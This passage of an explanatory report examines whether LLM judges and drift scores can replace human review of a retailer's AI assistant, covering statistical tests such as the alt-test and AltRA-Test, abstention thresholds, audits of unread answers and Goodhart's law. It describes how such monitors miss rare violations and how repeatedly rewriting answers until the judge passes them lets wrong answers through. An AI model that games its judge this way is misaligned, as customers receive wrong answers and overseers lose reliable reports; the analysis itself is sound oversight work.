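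Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply even if a person makes the final decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A drift score that only measures the assistant's overall performance is different because it isn't used to decide anything about an individual, but a score that automatically triggers the cancellation of a customer's refund might count as an automated decision.

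American guidance is less prescriptive. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends monitoring systems in use and providing ways to appeal and override their outputs. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices, including how to detect and manage drift. The request created no new duties and did not endorse a score as a substitute for clinicians.

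Hospitals may have little continuing human review for drift scores to replace. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Some of the hospitals may have had one that the studies did not mention. Where there was none, a drift score would add a check, but it would not justify leaving clinicians out.

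## Tests of whether an LLM judge can replace a human reviewer

Once the retailer has careful labels for a sample of answers, it can check whether an LLM judge is good enough to take over some of the labelling. Premise 3 requires only that the score agree with reviewers well enough. Researchers have proposed statistical tests that turn "well enough" into a yes-or-no decision. These tests assess whether an LLM can replace one person in a group of labellers, which is a narrower question than whether human review can stop.

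### Why accuracy against a majority label is not enough

A common check is to have several people label the same answers, treat the majority label as correct and count how often the judge matches it. The result is hard to interpret because a single person would not score 100% either. Suppose reviewers decide whether answers are polite, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A reviewer would match the majority of three others on only 88% of answers. On a harder question, where each is right 70% of the time, the figure is 61%. A judge that matches the majority 80% of the time does worse than a typical reviewer on the first question and better on the second.

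*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real data. In one task with 16 possible labels, two people chose the same label only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of items and passed the paper's test for replacing a person. In another task, experts chose the better of two conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items but failed the test. The second task also had fewer items per person, which makes passing harder.

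### Non-inferiority

Finding no significant difference between the judge and a reviewer also doesn't show that they are equally good. Suppose both grade 50 answers for which the retailer has careful labels. The reviewer is right on 45 and the judge on 40. On nine answers only the reviewer is right, and on four only the judge is. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time, so the difference is not significant. But the sample is too small to rule out a large gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from the judge being 24 percentage points less accurate to four points more accurate.

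In a non-inferiority test, the retailer fixes a margin in advance, say five points. The test starts from the assumption that the judge is less accurate than the reviewer by at least that much, and the judge passes only if the data make this implausible. With 50 answers, the judge in the example fails. With 5,000 answers, a judge that was 1.2 points less accurate might differ significantly from the reviewer and still pass, because the data could rule out a gap of five points.

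### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues' test, the alt-test for short, applies this idea when nobody knows the true labels. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps:

1. Hold out one annotator and keep the others as the reference.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the LLM, and the share who chose the same label as the held-out person.
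3. Calculate ρ(LLM), the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as the person, and ρ(person), the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ(LLM) > ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost.
5. Repeat this with each annotator held out in turn, and correct for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

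Suppose three of the retailer's reviewers label 100 answers. One reviewer is held out, and that reviewer and the LLM are each compared with the other two. The LLM agrees with them better on eight answers, the held-out reviewer does on ten, and they tie on 82. Ties count for both, so ρ(LLM) is 0.90 and ρ(person) is 0.92. With ε at 0.15, the LLM wins if the test shows that it is less than 0.15 behind. If the true gap were 0.15, the LLM would do this well only about 0.15% of the time, so it wins against this reviewer even though the reviewer did slightly better.

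Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose labels are the most expensive and usually the most reliable. These values let the LLM fall furthest behind the humans when it would replace experts. The choice of ε can decide the outcome. In their experiments, almost every LLM passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every one failed when it was below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers can justify them, and list the harm from labelling mistakes as one consideration. The retailer would need a small ε for its identity-check clause, because a refund to an impostor is just as harmful when labelling is cheaper.

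The team tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed with some prompting method. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the LLMs they tried passed the test for colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. This variation is another reason for the retailer to test a judge clause by clause.

Rare labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose a random sample of 100 answers contains one violation, which all three reviewers spot. A judge that approves every answer would tie with each reviewer on 99 answers and lose on one, so it would easily win against all three. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can pass the test and propose giving rare labels more weight. In this example, the violation would count as much as the other 99 answers together, and the judge would fail. But the result would then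 depend almost entirely on one answer, and the effective sample size would fall from 100 to about four by their formula.

### AltRA-Test

The alt-test has to know who gave each label, and each person has to label a fair number of the items. This can be awkward for a retailer whose reviewers work in shifts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, a team that includes Calderon and Reichart, remove the requirement. Their test needs only three or more human labels per item, no matter whose they are. It works as follows:

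1. Draw items at random from the labelled set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. For each item, pick three of its human labels at random to form a human panel.
3. Copy the panel and swap one label for the LLM's to form a mixed panel.
4. Across all the items, calculate the agreement within the human panels, R(human), and within the mixed panels, R(mixed).
5. Add a margin ε to R(mixed) − R(human), and repeat the whole procedure a few hundred times. The LLM passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

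The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which reads like kappa and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The margin depends on how much people disagree:

ε = c × (k₀ / k) × (1 − R(human))

Here c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the user will accept, k is the number of labels in a panel, and k₀ is the panel size at which the researchers calibrated c. The ratio k₀/k shrinks the margin for larger panels, in which a single label has less effect. With human agreement of 0.60, a panel of three (the calibration size) and the recommended c of 0.1, the margin is:

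ε = 0.1 × (3/3) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04

Panel agreement may therefore fall from 0.60 to no lower than 0.56. Agreement between the LLM and a person may fall slightly further, because one of the three pairs in a mixed panel still consists of two people. If the LLM uses each label about as often as people do, a panel agreement of 0.56 corresponds to an agreement of 0.54 between the LLM and a person, compared with 0.60 between two people.

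Human agreement was 0.60 on one of the real datasets, which contains ratings of machine-written summaries. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in the panel, agreement rose to 0.65 and the model passed. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreement averaged 0.58. This was within the margin, but the model failed because agreement fell by more than the margin in too many of the repeats.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated people and LLMs whose error rates they had set. With 200 items, it passed 98% of the LLMs that made fewer errors than the people and about 1% of those that made more. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the better LLMs. The test did worst on tasks with only two labels, where it passed 82% of the better LLMs even with 200 items. The retailer's task also has two labels, "violation" and "acceptable".

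The team then tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which told the LLM to reason before answering, 71 of 201 judge–dataset pairs passed (35%). With the best prompting technique for each judge, 95 passed (47%). The outcome depended mainly on the task. Every judge passed the test for star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed it for the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments.

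The figure of 95 may be slightly too high. Picking the best of up to five techniques on the same items gives an LLM several chances to pass by luck, and the mathematical guarantee assumes that nobody used the test items to choose the prompt. The retailer should choose its prompt on one sample and run the test on another.

One dataset, made up of small photographs, had known correct labels, so the team could compare the test's decisions with accuracy. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and all 36 less accurate combinations failed.

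About 100 items were often enough for an LLM to pass the test. LLMs that passed with 300 items typically needed at least 111. Reliable results also require people to agree with one another. In simulations, an LLM that chose labels at random never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

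AltRA-Test and the alt-test often disagree. On the nine datasets where both could be run, they gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases (a kappa of 0.44), although they passed similar numbers of LLMs (44 and 42). On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine LLMs and the alt-test passed none. Without true labels, nobody can tell which verdict was right, so the retailer should choose its test before it sees the results.

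### The Statistical Turing Test

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) examine whether an LLM can join a group of human annotators unnoticed. Their Statistical Turing Test replaces all of a person's labels with the LLM's, one person at a time, and compares agreement in the new groups with agreement in the original group. The margin for this comparison depends on how much agreement differs between two separate groups of people.

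This is an equivalence test, so agreement must neither fall nor rise by more than the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the LLM differs from people, so a small p-value counts in the LLM's favour. The LLM passed on film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a set of fact-checked political claims (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result leaves open whether the LLM differs from people.

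An LLM can fail an equivalence test by being better than people. When Omar and colleagues applied an equivalence rule with the same margin to their simulations, the share of LLMs better than people that passed fell from 98% to 3%. An equivalence test makes sense for a study of how opinions vary, because an unusually consistent annotator would distort the results. The retailer wants correct labels and would welcome a judge more reliable than its reviewers, so a non-inferiority test suits it better.

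### From passing a test to stopping review

In AltRA-Test's standard panel, people provide two of the three labels, so a pass supports replacing one person but not all three. Suppose three people spend 100 hours in total labeling each of the 1,000 answers in the retailer's audit. If the judge passed, it could replace one of them and save about 33 hours.

Calderon and colleagues go further and say that researchers can rely on an LLM's labels once it has passed the test on a small sample. This is reasonable if one person would otherwise label each remaining item, but less so if a panel would. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 97% of the time. Replacing all three with a judge that is as accurate as one of them would raise the error rate from about 3% to 10%.

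The judge and the reviewers can also share a mistake, such as relying on the outdated policy page. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect shared errors, a limitation of every test that uses human labels as its reference. When they simulated people and LLMs that tended towards the same wrong label, the test still passed only 2% of the LLMs that made more errors than the people. The comparison therefore remained sound, but a pass would not show that either the people or the LLM was right.

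A pass also doesn't rule out rare, severe misses, because both tests measure the LLM's overall agreement with people on the sampled items. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly answers approve refunds to impostors, and the judge misses all of them. A random sample of 100 answers would have only about a 2% chance of including one. For high-stakes uses, Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the LLM to win against more than half of the annotators, and they say researchers can give certain labels more weight when measuring agreement. Neither change helps if the sample contains no such refund, so the retailer would need a much larger sample or one that deliberately includes known violations.

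The results also apply only to the kind of items the retailer sampled. The guarantee for AltRA-Test assumes the items are independent draws from one unchanging population, and that the model and prompt stay fixed. A pass based on December's answers would not show that the judge can recognise wrong answers about January's shorter return window, and updating the judge would also violate the assumptions. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, with one statistical correction across all of them, and reporting how many the LLM passes. This works for domains that exist today, such as refunds and delivery questions, but the retailer cannot sample next month's answers in advance.

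An LLM judge can pass a test overall but fail it for a subgroup of raters. Omar and colleagues used a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four LLMs passed when the test pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

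These failures were narrow, and some may be due to chance. A judge with an independent 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 about half the time. Omar and colleagues recommend testing a group separately when its perspective matters, and correcting for the number of tests.

The retailer may care more about differences between customers than differences between reviewers. For example, a judge might agree well with reviewers overall but misread messages from customers who write in a second language. The retailer could check this by running the test on those conversations alone, which would take about 100 conversations with at least three human labels each.

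## Deciding which outputs go unread, and how many must still be read

An LLM judge that passes one of these tests can take over some labelling, but the retailer still has to decide which answers nobody will read. Under triage, that decision depends on premise 4, that the answers the score passes contain violations at a known and tolerable rate. Agreement statistics do not give this rate, so people have to read some of the answers the score would pass to measure it.

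### Setting a threshold

Suppose the retailer's judge gives every answer a drift score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a larger deviation from the specification. To calibrate the score, the retailer draws answers at random, has careful reviewers label them without seeing the scores, and calculates the violation rate in each band of scores. The table shows what the retailer would find if it could label a whole month's answers.

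| Score | Answers | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 80,000 | 30 | 0.04% |
| 20–40 | 14,150 | 70 | 0.5% |
| 40–60 | 3,900 | 200 | 5% |
| 60–80 | 1,300 | 300 | 23% |
| 80–100 | 650 | 400 | 62% |

Estimates from a real sample are less certain. Of 2,000 answers drawn at random, about 1,600 would come from the lowest band. If none of these were violations, the 95% upper limit on that band's rate would still be 0.19%, or 150 violations a month, which is five times the true number. The highest band would contribute only about 13 answers. The retailer can read extra answers from any band, as long as it picks them at random within the band and weights the results by the band's share of traffic.

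The threshold then depends on costs. Reading the answers in a band is worthwhile if:

violation rate × share of violations that reviewers catch × cost of a miss > cost of a read

Suppose a read costs $1, a miss costs $50 and reviewers catch every violation they see. Reading saves money in any band with a violation rate above 2%, so the threshold should be 40. The retailer would spend $5,850 a month on reading and lose $5,000 to the 100 violations it would miss. Reading nothing would cost $50,000 a month, and reading everything would cost $100,000.

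If a miss cost $500, the break-even rate would be 0.2% and the retailer should also read the 20–40 band, which would bring the total to 20,000 answers a month. Above about $2,700 per miss, it should read everything. The break-even rate doubles if reviewers catch only half of the violations they read. These figures use a single average cost per miss, but a refund to an impostor does far more damage than a rude reply, so the retailer may want a separate score and threshold for each clause.

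With a threshold of 40, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. The score flags 5,850 answers, of which 900 (15%) are violations. The other 94,150 go out unread, including 100 violations. Reading time falls by 94%, from about 3,300 hours a month to 195.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A threshold that looks good on one sample may have done well there by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, propose a way to allow for this. Their judge compares two texts and predicts which one most people would prefer. It also produces a confidence level, and when this is below a threshold the judge abstains. The method sets the threshold as follows:

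1. Collect a random sample of cases that people have labelled. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds the highest disagreement rate that the user will accept.

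Suppose the user wants at most 10% disagreement, with 90% confidence, and 100 cases are above the threshold. Up to five disagreements are acceptable. Six are too many because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would have six or fewer about 12% of the time, which is more than the 10% that 90% confidence allows.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often the judge met the target on the cases where it did not abstain.

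| Method | Cases judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4's judgement if its own confidence is at least 90% | 90% | 42% |
| Set GPT-4's threshold from the sample, with no allowance for chance | 58% | 48% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 56% | 91% |

The second row shows how overconfident GPT-4 was. To measure confidence better, the researchers simulated several annotators by giving the judge labelled examples from each one in turn, then measured how much the simulated annotators agreed. They also saved money by trying cheaper models first and calling GPT-4 only when those models' confidence was low. The models are now old, but the guarantee holds whichever model acts as judge, and a poor confidence measure only makes the judge abstain more often.

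In the retailer's case, a person would read any answer on which the judge abstains, and one reader may not be enough. On a set of chatbot conversations, individual raters agreed with the majority 90% of the time when the judge gave a verdict and 82% of the time when it abstained, so some of the uncertain cases were hard for people too.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and the later cases come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The judge still met the target in more than 90% of runs. But the users and their preferences had not changed, so the result is little evidence of how well the judge would do after an event such as January's shorter return window.

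The retailer should set a maximum violation rate for passed answers rather than rely on a high rate of agreement. Because violations are rare, agreement could be high even if most of them were missed. Checking the violation rate takes more labels. If the retailer labelled 500 passed answers and found no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.6%, or about 560 violations a month among the 94,150 unread answers.

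Alternatively, it could limit the share of violations that the score misses. Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024, can do this if raising the number of flags never adds misses and the next violation is like a random draw from the same source as the calibration cases. With n known violations and a target of 10%, the retailer picks the highest threshold for which:

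(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 10%

With 49 known violations, the score may miss four. This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the retailer could have drawn, so an unlucky sample may still produce a threshold that misses more than 10% of violations. *Trust or Escalate* limits that risk for each sample. At 95% confidence, its method would allow only one miss out of 49. Either way, the retailer would have to read about 4,900 random answers to find 49 violations.

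### A pipeline with a judge and human reviewers

*KG2Cypher* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working system of this kind at the Korean internet company NAVER. The system produces training examples for a model that turns questions into database queries. Software writes each query from facts in the database, and an LLM writes a question to match. A judge then gives the pair 0, 1 or 2 points each for faithfulness to the query, fluency and completeness. Pairs with full marks pass, and people check the rest and either keep or correct them.

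The researchers calibrated the judge on 200 pairs that people had scored. Its average error on faithfulness was 0.314 points, above the limit of 0.27. An LLM rewrote the judge's scoring guide using the human scorers' comments, and after three rounds the error had fallen to 0.251. The rewriting and the measurement apparently used the same 200 pairs, so the judge may do slightly worse on new ones.

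Average error is a weak safeguard when most pairs are good. If people took one point off 10% of the pairs, a judge that gave everything full marks would have an average error of only 0.10. Choi and colleagues therefore also track the share of human deductions that the judge catches. Before the rewriting, it caught 60% for faithfulness and 54% for fluency. Fluency still passed the calibration check, so the required catch rate cannot have been above 54%.

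They report neither a catch rate after the rewriting nor a random check of the pairs that passed. These gaps matter less for training data, where a few faulty examples may do little harm, than they would for answers to customers. The retailer should check the outputs its judge has passed.

### Auditing the unread answers

Suppose reviewers spend ten hours each month auditing a random sample of 300 unread answers. About 0.106% of unread answers are violations, so the probability that the audit finds none is 0.99894³⁰⁰, or 73%.

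If the score's sensitivity drops from 90% to 50%, the number of violations among the unread answers rises from 100 to 500, or about 0.53% of those answers. An audit of 300 of them would still find no violations 20% of the time. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the score is working, and a larger audit is more likely to reveal a decline.

| Unread answers audited | Hours | 95% upper limit if none is a violation | Chance of finding none at 90% sensitivity | Chance of finding none at 50% sensitivity |
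|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 1.0% | 73% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.3% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 4% | practically zero |

If reviewers read n random outputs and find no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer therefore needs about 3,000 reads without a violation.

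The retailer will probably not get 3,000 clean reads, because the true violation rate among unread answers is 0.106%. Even a score with 95% sensitivity, which would leave a rate of 0.053%, would produce 3,000 clean reads only a fifth of the time. Showing that a rate is below a limit takes luck unless the limit is well above the true rate. To have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 0.2%, the retailer would need to read about 11,000 of the answers that would otherwise go unread, and could accept up to 14 violations among them. At around 900 reads a month, this would take about a year, and the result would be meaningful only if the score, the assistant and the customers stayed much the same throughout.

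Detecting a serious decline takes less work. With 1,000 reads a month and an alarm at four or more violations, the retailer would get a false alarm in about 2% of months and catch the drop to 50% sensitivity in 77%.

The audit can be more efficient if it concentrates on answers just below the threshold. The 20–40 band contains 70 of the 100 missed violations but only 15% of the unread answers. If 200 of the 300 reads came from that band, the chance of finding at least one violation would rise from 27% to 64%. But the lowest band needs some reads too, because an answer that promises a call from a supervisor breaks no clause in the specification and so may get a very low score.

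All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they miss half, the chance of a clean audit of 300 answers rises from 73% to 85%, and 3,000 clean reads show only that the violation rate is below 0.2%. Violations are so rare among the unread answers that the prevalence effect makes such misses likely. The retailer can mix the audit answers with flagged ones so that reviewers find violations regularly, and hide the scores so that they don't know which answers the judge has passed.

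### Why flagged answers cannot reveal misses

Monitoring the score still requires the audit, even though reviewers already read and label 5,850 flagged answers a month. The table compares two months to show why those labels are not enough.

| | Good month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Violations among flagged answers | 900 | 900 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 4,950 | 4,910 |
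| Share of flagged answers that are violations | 15% | 15% |
| Violations that reach customers | 100 | 900 |

The reviewers' work looks the same in both months, although nine times as many violations reach customers in the second. Labels from flagged answers can show how many flags are false alarms, but they contain no information about the answers the score passed. If the retailer also uses these labels to improve its judge, it will learn how to reduce false alarms but may miss more violations without noticing.

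Some businesses find out about missed cases later. Solozobov explains that banks learn about most fraudulent card payments days or weeks afterwards, when customers report charges they did not authorise. The retailer cannot rely on customers in this way, because their complaints are another selective sample. Customers will complain if they are wrongly refused a refund, but someone who received $150 without the necessary approval has no reason to.

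Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, warn that a judge's abstentions can similarly bias an evaluation if they are related to how well the system performed. If the retailer's judge abstains mostly on difficult refund disputes, the violation rate among the answers it does judge will be too low.

### Correcting a judge's count

Under rate estimation, the retailer wants to know how many violations there are and does not need to find each one. The judge flags 5.85% of answers, which is nearly six times the true violation rate, because most of the flags are false alarms. If the retailer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for this. The flagged share is:

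flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Here θ is the true violation rate. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085/0.85, which is exactly 1%.

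When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. Suppose the retailer assumes a specificity of 95%, but the true figure is 94%. The judge flags 6.84% of answers and the formula gives 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If the true specificity is 96%, the formula gives −0.16%, which is impossible. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the estimate is still 0.9%.

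Both error rates come from human labels, so the estimate is subject to uncertainty in those rates as well as in the judge's count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals that include both sources.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused if its decisions depend only on whether an answer is right, and not on which model wrote it. He tested this assumption by having LLM judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. He summarised each judge's quality as J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's.

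Any mismatch in the error rates produces a bias, which the formula magnifies by dividing by J. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing the error rates gave a confident result that the wrong model was more accurate. In some of his simulations, the corrected figures were worse than the judge's original ones. He recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. The retailer should do the same when it replaces the model behind its assistant.

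Another approach, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), builds the judge's error rates into the estimation and can let them differ between kinds of output. For example, the retailer might expect its judge to make fewer errors on refunds than on politeness.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to measure the judge's net error directly. The retailer draws a random sample for people to label and runs the judge on all the answers. The basic estimate is:

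violation rate = share flagged among the unlabelled answers + (violation rate in the labelled sample − share flagged in the labelled sample)

Suppose the retailer labels 1,000 answers and finds 12 violations, while the judge flags 65 of the same answers and 5.85% of the rest. The estimated violation rate is 5.85% + (1.2% − 6.5%), or 0.55%. Such estimates are correct on average however bad the judge is, because the term in brackets cancels the judge's bias. But here that term varies a lot by chance, since the judge makes many more mistakes than the assistant.

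A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

violation rate = violation rate in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged among the unlabelled answers − share flagged in the labelled sample)

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the true labels. For the retailer it is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 1.2% + 0.15 × (5.85% − 6.5%), or 1.1%. The formula lowers the estimate a little because the judge flagged more of the labelled sample than usual, so that sample probably contained slightly more violations too.

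The next table compares how precisely each method would estimate the retailer's true rate of 1% from 1,000 labels.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.82 |
| Basic PPI | 0.70 |
| PPI++ | 0.29 |

Two of the three methods that use a judge of this quality do worse than ignoring the judge. The gap between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ is consistent with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), where PPI++ and two related methods gave intervals about three times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's on real model comparisons.

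PPI++ needs new human labels for every system and period that the retailer wants to measure, so it cannot eliminate human reading. Rogan–Gladen seems to avoid this requirement, but the retailer would need some of those labels anyway to check that the judge's old error rates still hold.

### How many labels a judge can save

The improvement from 0.31 to 0.29 in that table is small, and Dorner and colleagues prove that no cleverer formula would do much better. They consider every method that is correct on average and combines randomly chosen human labels with any number of yes-or-no judgements from a judge. The best possible method makes each human label worth at most this many:

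1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. For the retailer's judge, ρ² is 0.13, so labeling 1,000 answers and using the judge gives about the same precision as labeling 1,150 without it, which is 13% fewer answers to label.

Their main result is that the factor cannot exceed two if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system's outputs are acceptable. The retailer's judge meets this condition, since it is right about 95% of the time and the assistant's answers are acceptable 99% of the time. The factor is limited because, when the assistant makes fewer mistakes than the judge, most disagreements between them come from the judge's mistakes, so a flag is only weak evidence that the assistant was wrong.

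A better judge can exceed the limit. If specificity rose from 95% to 99.5%, the judge would be right 99.4% of the time, more often than the assistant, and 1,000 labels would be worth up to about 2,360. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated system could multiply the value of labels by up to four. They expect larger savings on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The retailer's refund limit is an example, because software can compare the amount with $100 almost perfectly. But judging whether an answer was polite may be no easier than writing a polite one.

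High agreement between the judge and human reviewers does not guarantee that the judge saves any labels. For any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, the researchers construct a case in which it saves none. At the retailer, for example, a judge that flagged 1% of answers at random would agree with careful reviewers 98% of the time without reducing the number of labels needed.

In the experiments, the factor stayed below two on both main benchmarks, often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels raised the factor. With one such judge, it slightly exceeded two when the evaluated model was 5% less accurate than the judge, but it stayed below two for models of similar or greater ability.

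The proof covers labels drawn uniformly at random. Sampling some bands of scores more heavily can do somewhat better, but the researchers found that this also rarely gave more than a factor-of-two improvement for the strongest models. If the retailer already uses triage, reviewers know exactly how many violations the flagged answers contain, and only the unread answers remain uncertain. A random audit of 300 unread answers then estimates the overall rate about as precisely as 3,150 labels drawn from all answers. That precision also depends on reading all 5,850 flagged answers, so this method is useful to a retailer that already reads them to stop violations but inefficient for one that only wants the rate.

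The same judge can therefore cut reading by 94% under triage but by only 13% under rate estimation. Triage saves more because it replaces reading every answer and accepts some misses. Rate estimation needs only a small sample to begin with, and most of the judge's flags are too unreliable to shrink it much further.

### Monitoring with a few labels at a time

The retailer will want to repeat these estimates as new answers arrive, but false alarms accumulate with ordinary confidence intervals, as they do with repeated drift checks. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, part of a software library's documentation, shows this in a simulation where the true failure rate stayed at 30%, below the alarm level of 35%, and the overall false-alarm rate was supposed to stay within 20%. Checking a new interval after each of 100 batches pushed the false-alarm rate past 20% before the end,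 while two monitors designed for repeated checks raised hardly any false alarms.

Such monitors use "anytime-valid" limits, which are wide enough to hold at every check at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a monitor of this kind that uses true labels. It raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance, so a harmless change such as the retailer's Christmas rush does not trigger it.

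*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge to this monitor. At each step, the monitor uses PPI to combine a few human labels with a larger number of judge labels. The human labels correct the judge's bias, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the judge is bad, though the alarm then comes later.

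The test of the monitor used a small LLM that answered questions, with one human label and 15 judge labels per step. From step 200, the test included questions that were too hard for the model, and by step 280 the model's average error rate exceeded the permitted level. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. The judge therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220, which saved about 30 human labels. Stronger judges led to earlier alarms, on average at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and about step 509 with the weakest judge.

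These delays are long partly because the monitor tracks the average error rate since the start, which rises slowly when a recent failure follows a long good period. Suppose the retailer's assistant has a violation rate of 1% for 12 months, then 9% after the return window changes. If the alarm is set at an average of 2%, the true average will take more than seven weeks to reach it, even with every answer labelled. Zhang and colleagues designed their monitor for persistent declines and point to other methods for sudden ones.

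The retailer could restart the average every quarter, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. For a jump this large, reading 100 fresh random answers a month, as in the earlier return-window example, is simpler and faster.

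## How a validated score stops being valid

Premise 5 is that the other four premises stay true once people rely on the score. The retailer validated its score on one version of the assistant, with one version of the judge, using a few months of messages. If any of these changes, the measured sensitivity and specificity may no longer apply, and the retailer will have fewer human labels for detecting the problem.

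### Optimising for the score

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The familiar form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

The regressional form involves only luck. Suppose the retailer tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the one with the best score. If luck and real quality contribute equally to the differences in score, the winner's quality will on average be only half as far above the mean as its score. Scoring the winner again on new answers removes this exaggeration.

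In the extremal form, a pattern that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. One apology makes a reply to a complaint more polite, but ten make it worse. In the causal form, people act on something that accompanies quality without causing it. Correct answers about returns may often link to the policy page, but adding a link does not make an answer correct. In the adversarial form, someone with other aims, such as a supplier whose fee depends on the score, exploits the measure.

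Optimisation can happen without training. Suppose the retailer's software makes the assistant rewrite each flagged answer until the judge passes it. If violations are random slips, this works well, because a fresh attempt is usually acceptable. With the judge from the triage example, only about 106 of the 100,000 final answers would be violations.

But suppose the violations come from 1,000 questions that the assistant gets wrong every time, and the judge has a 10% chance of missing the violation on each attempt. A wrong answer then passes after ten attempts on average. All 1,000 violations reach customers with good scores, whereas reviewers would have seen 900 of them under triage. The retailer should send an answer to a person after one or two failed attempts and track the scores of first attempts.

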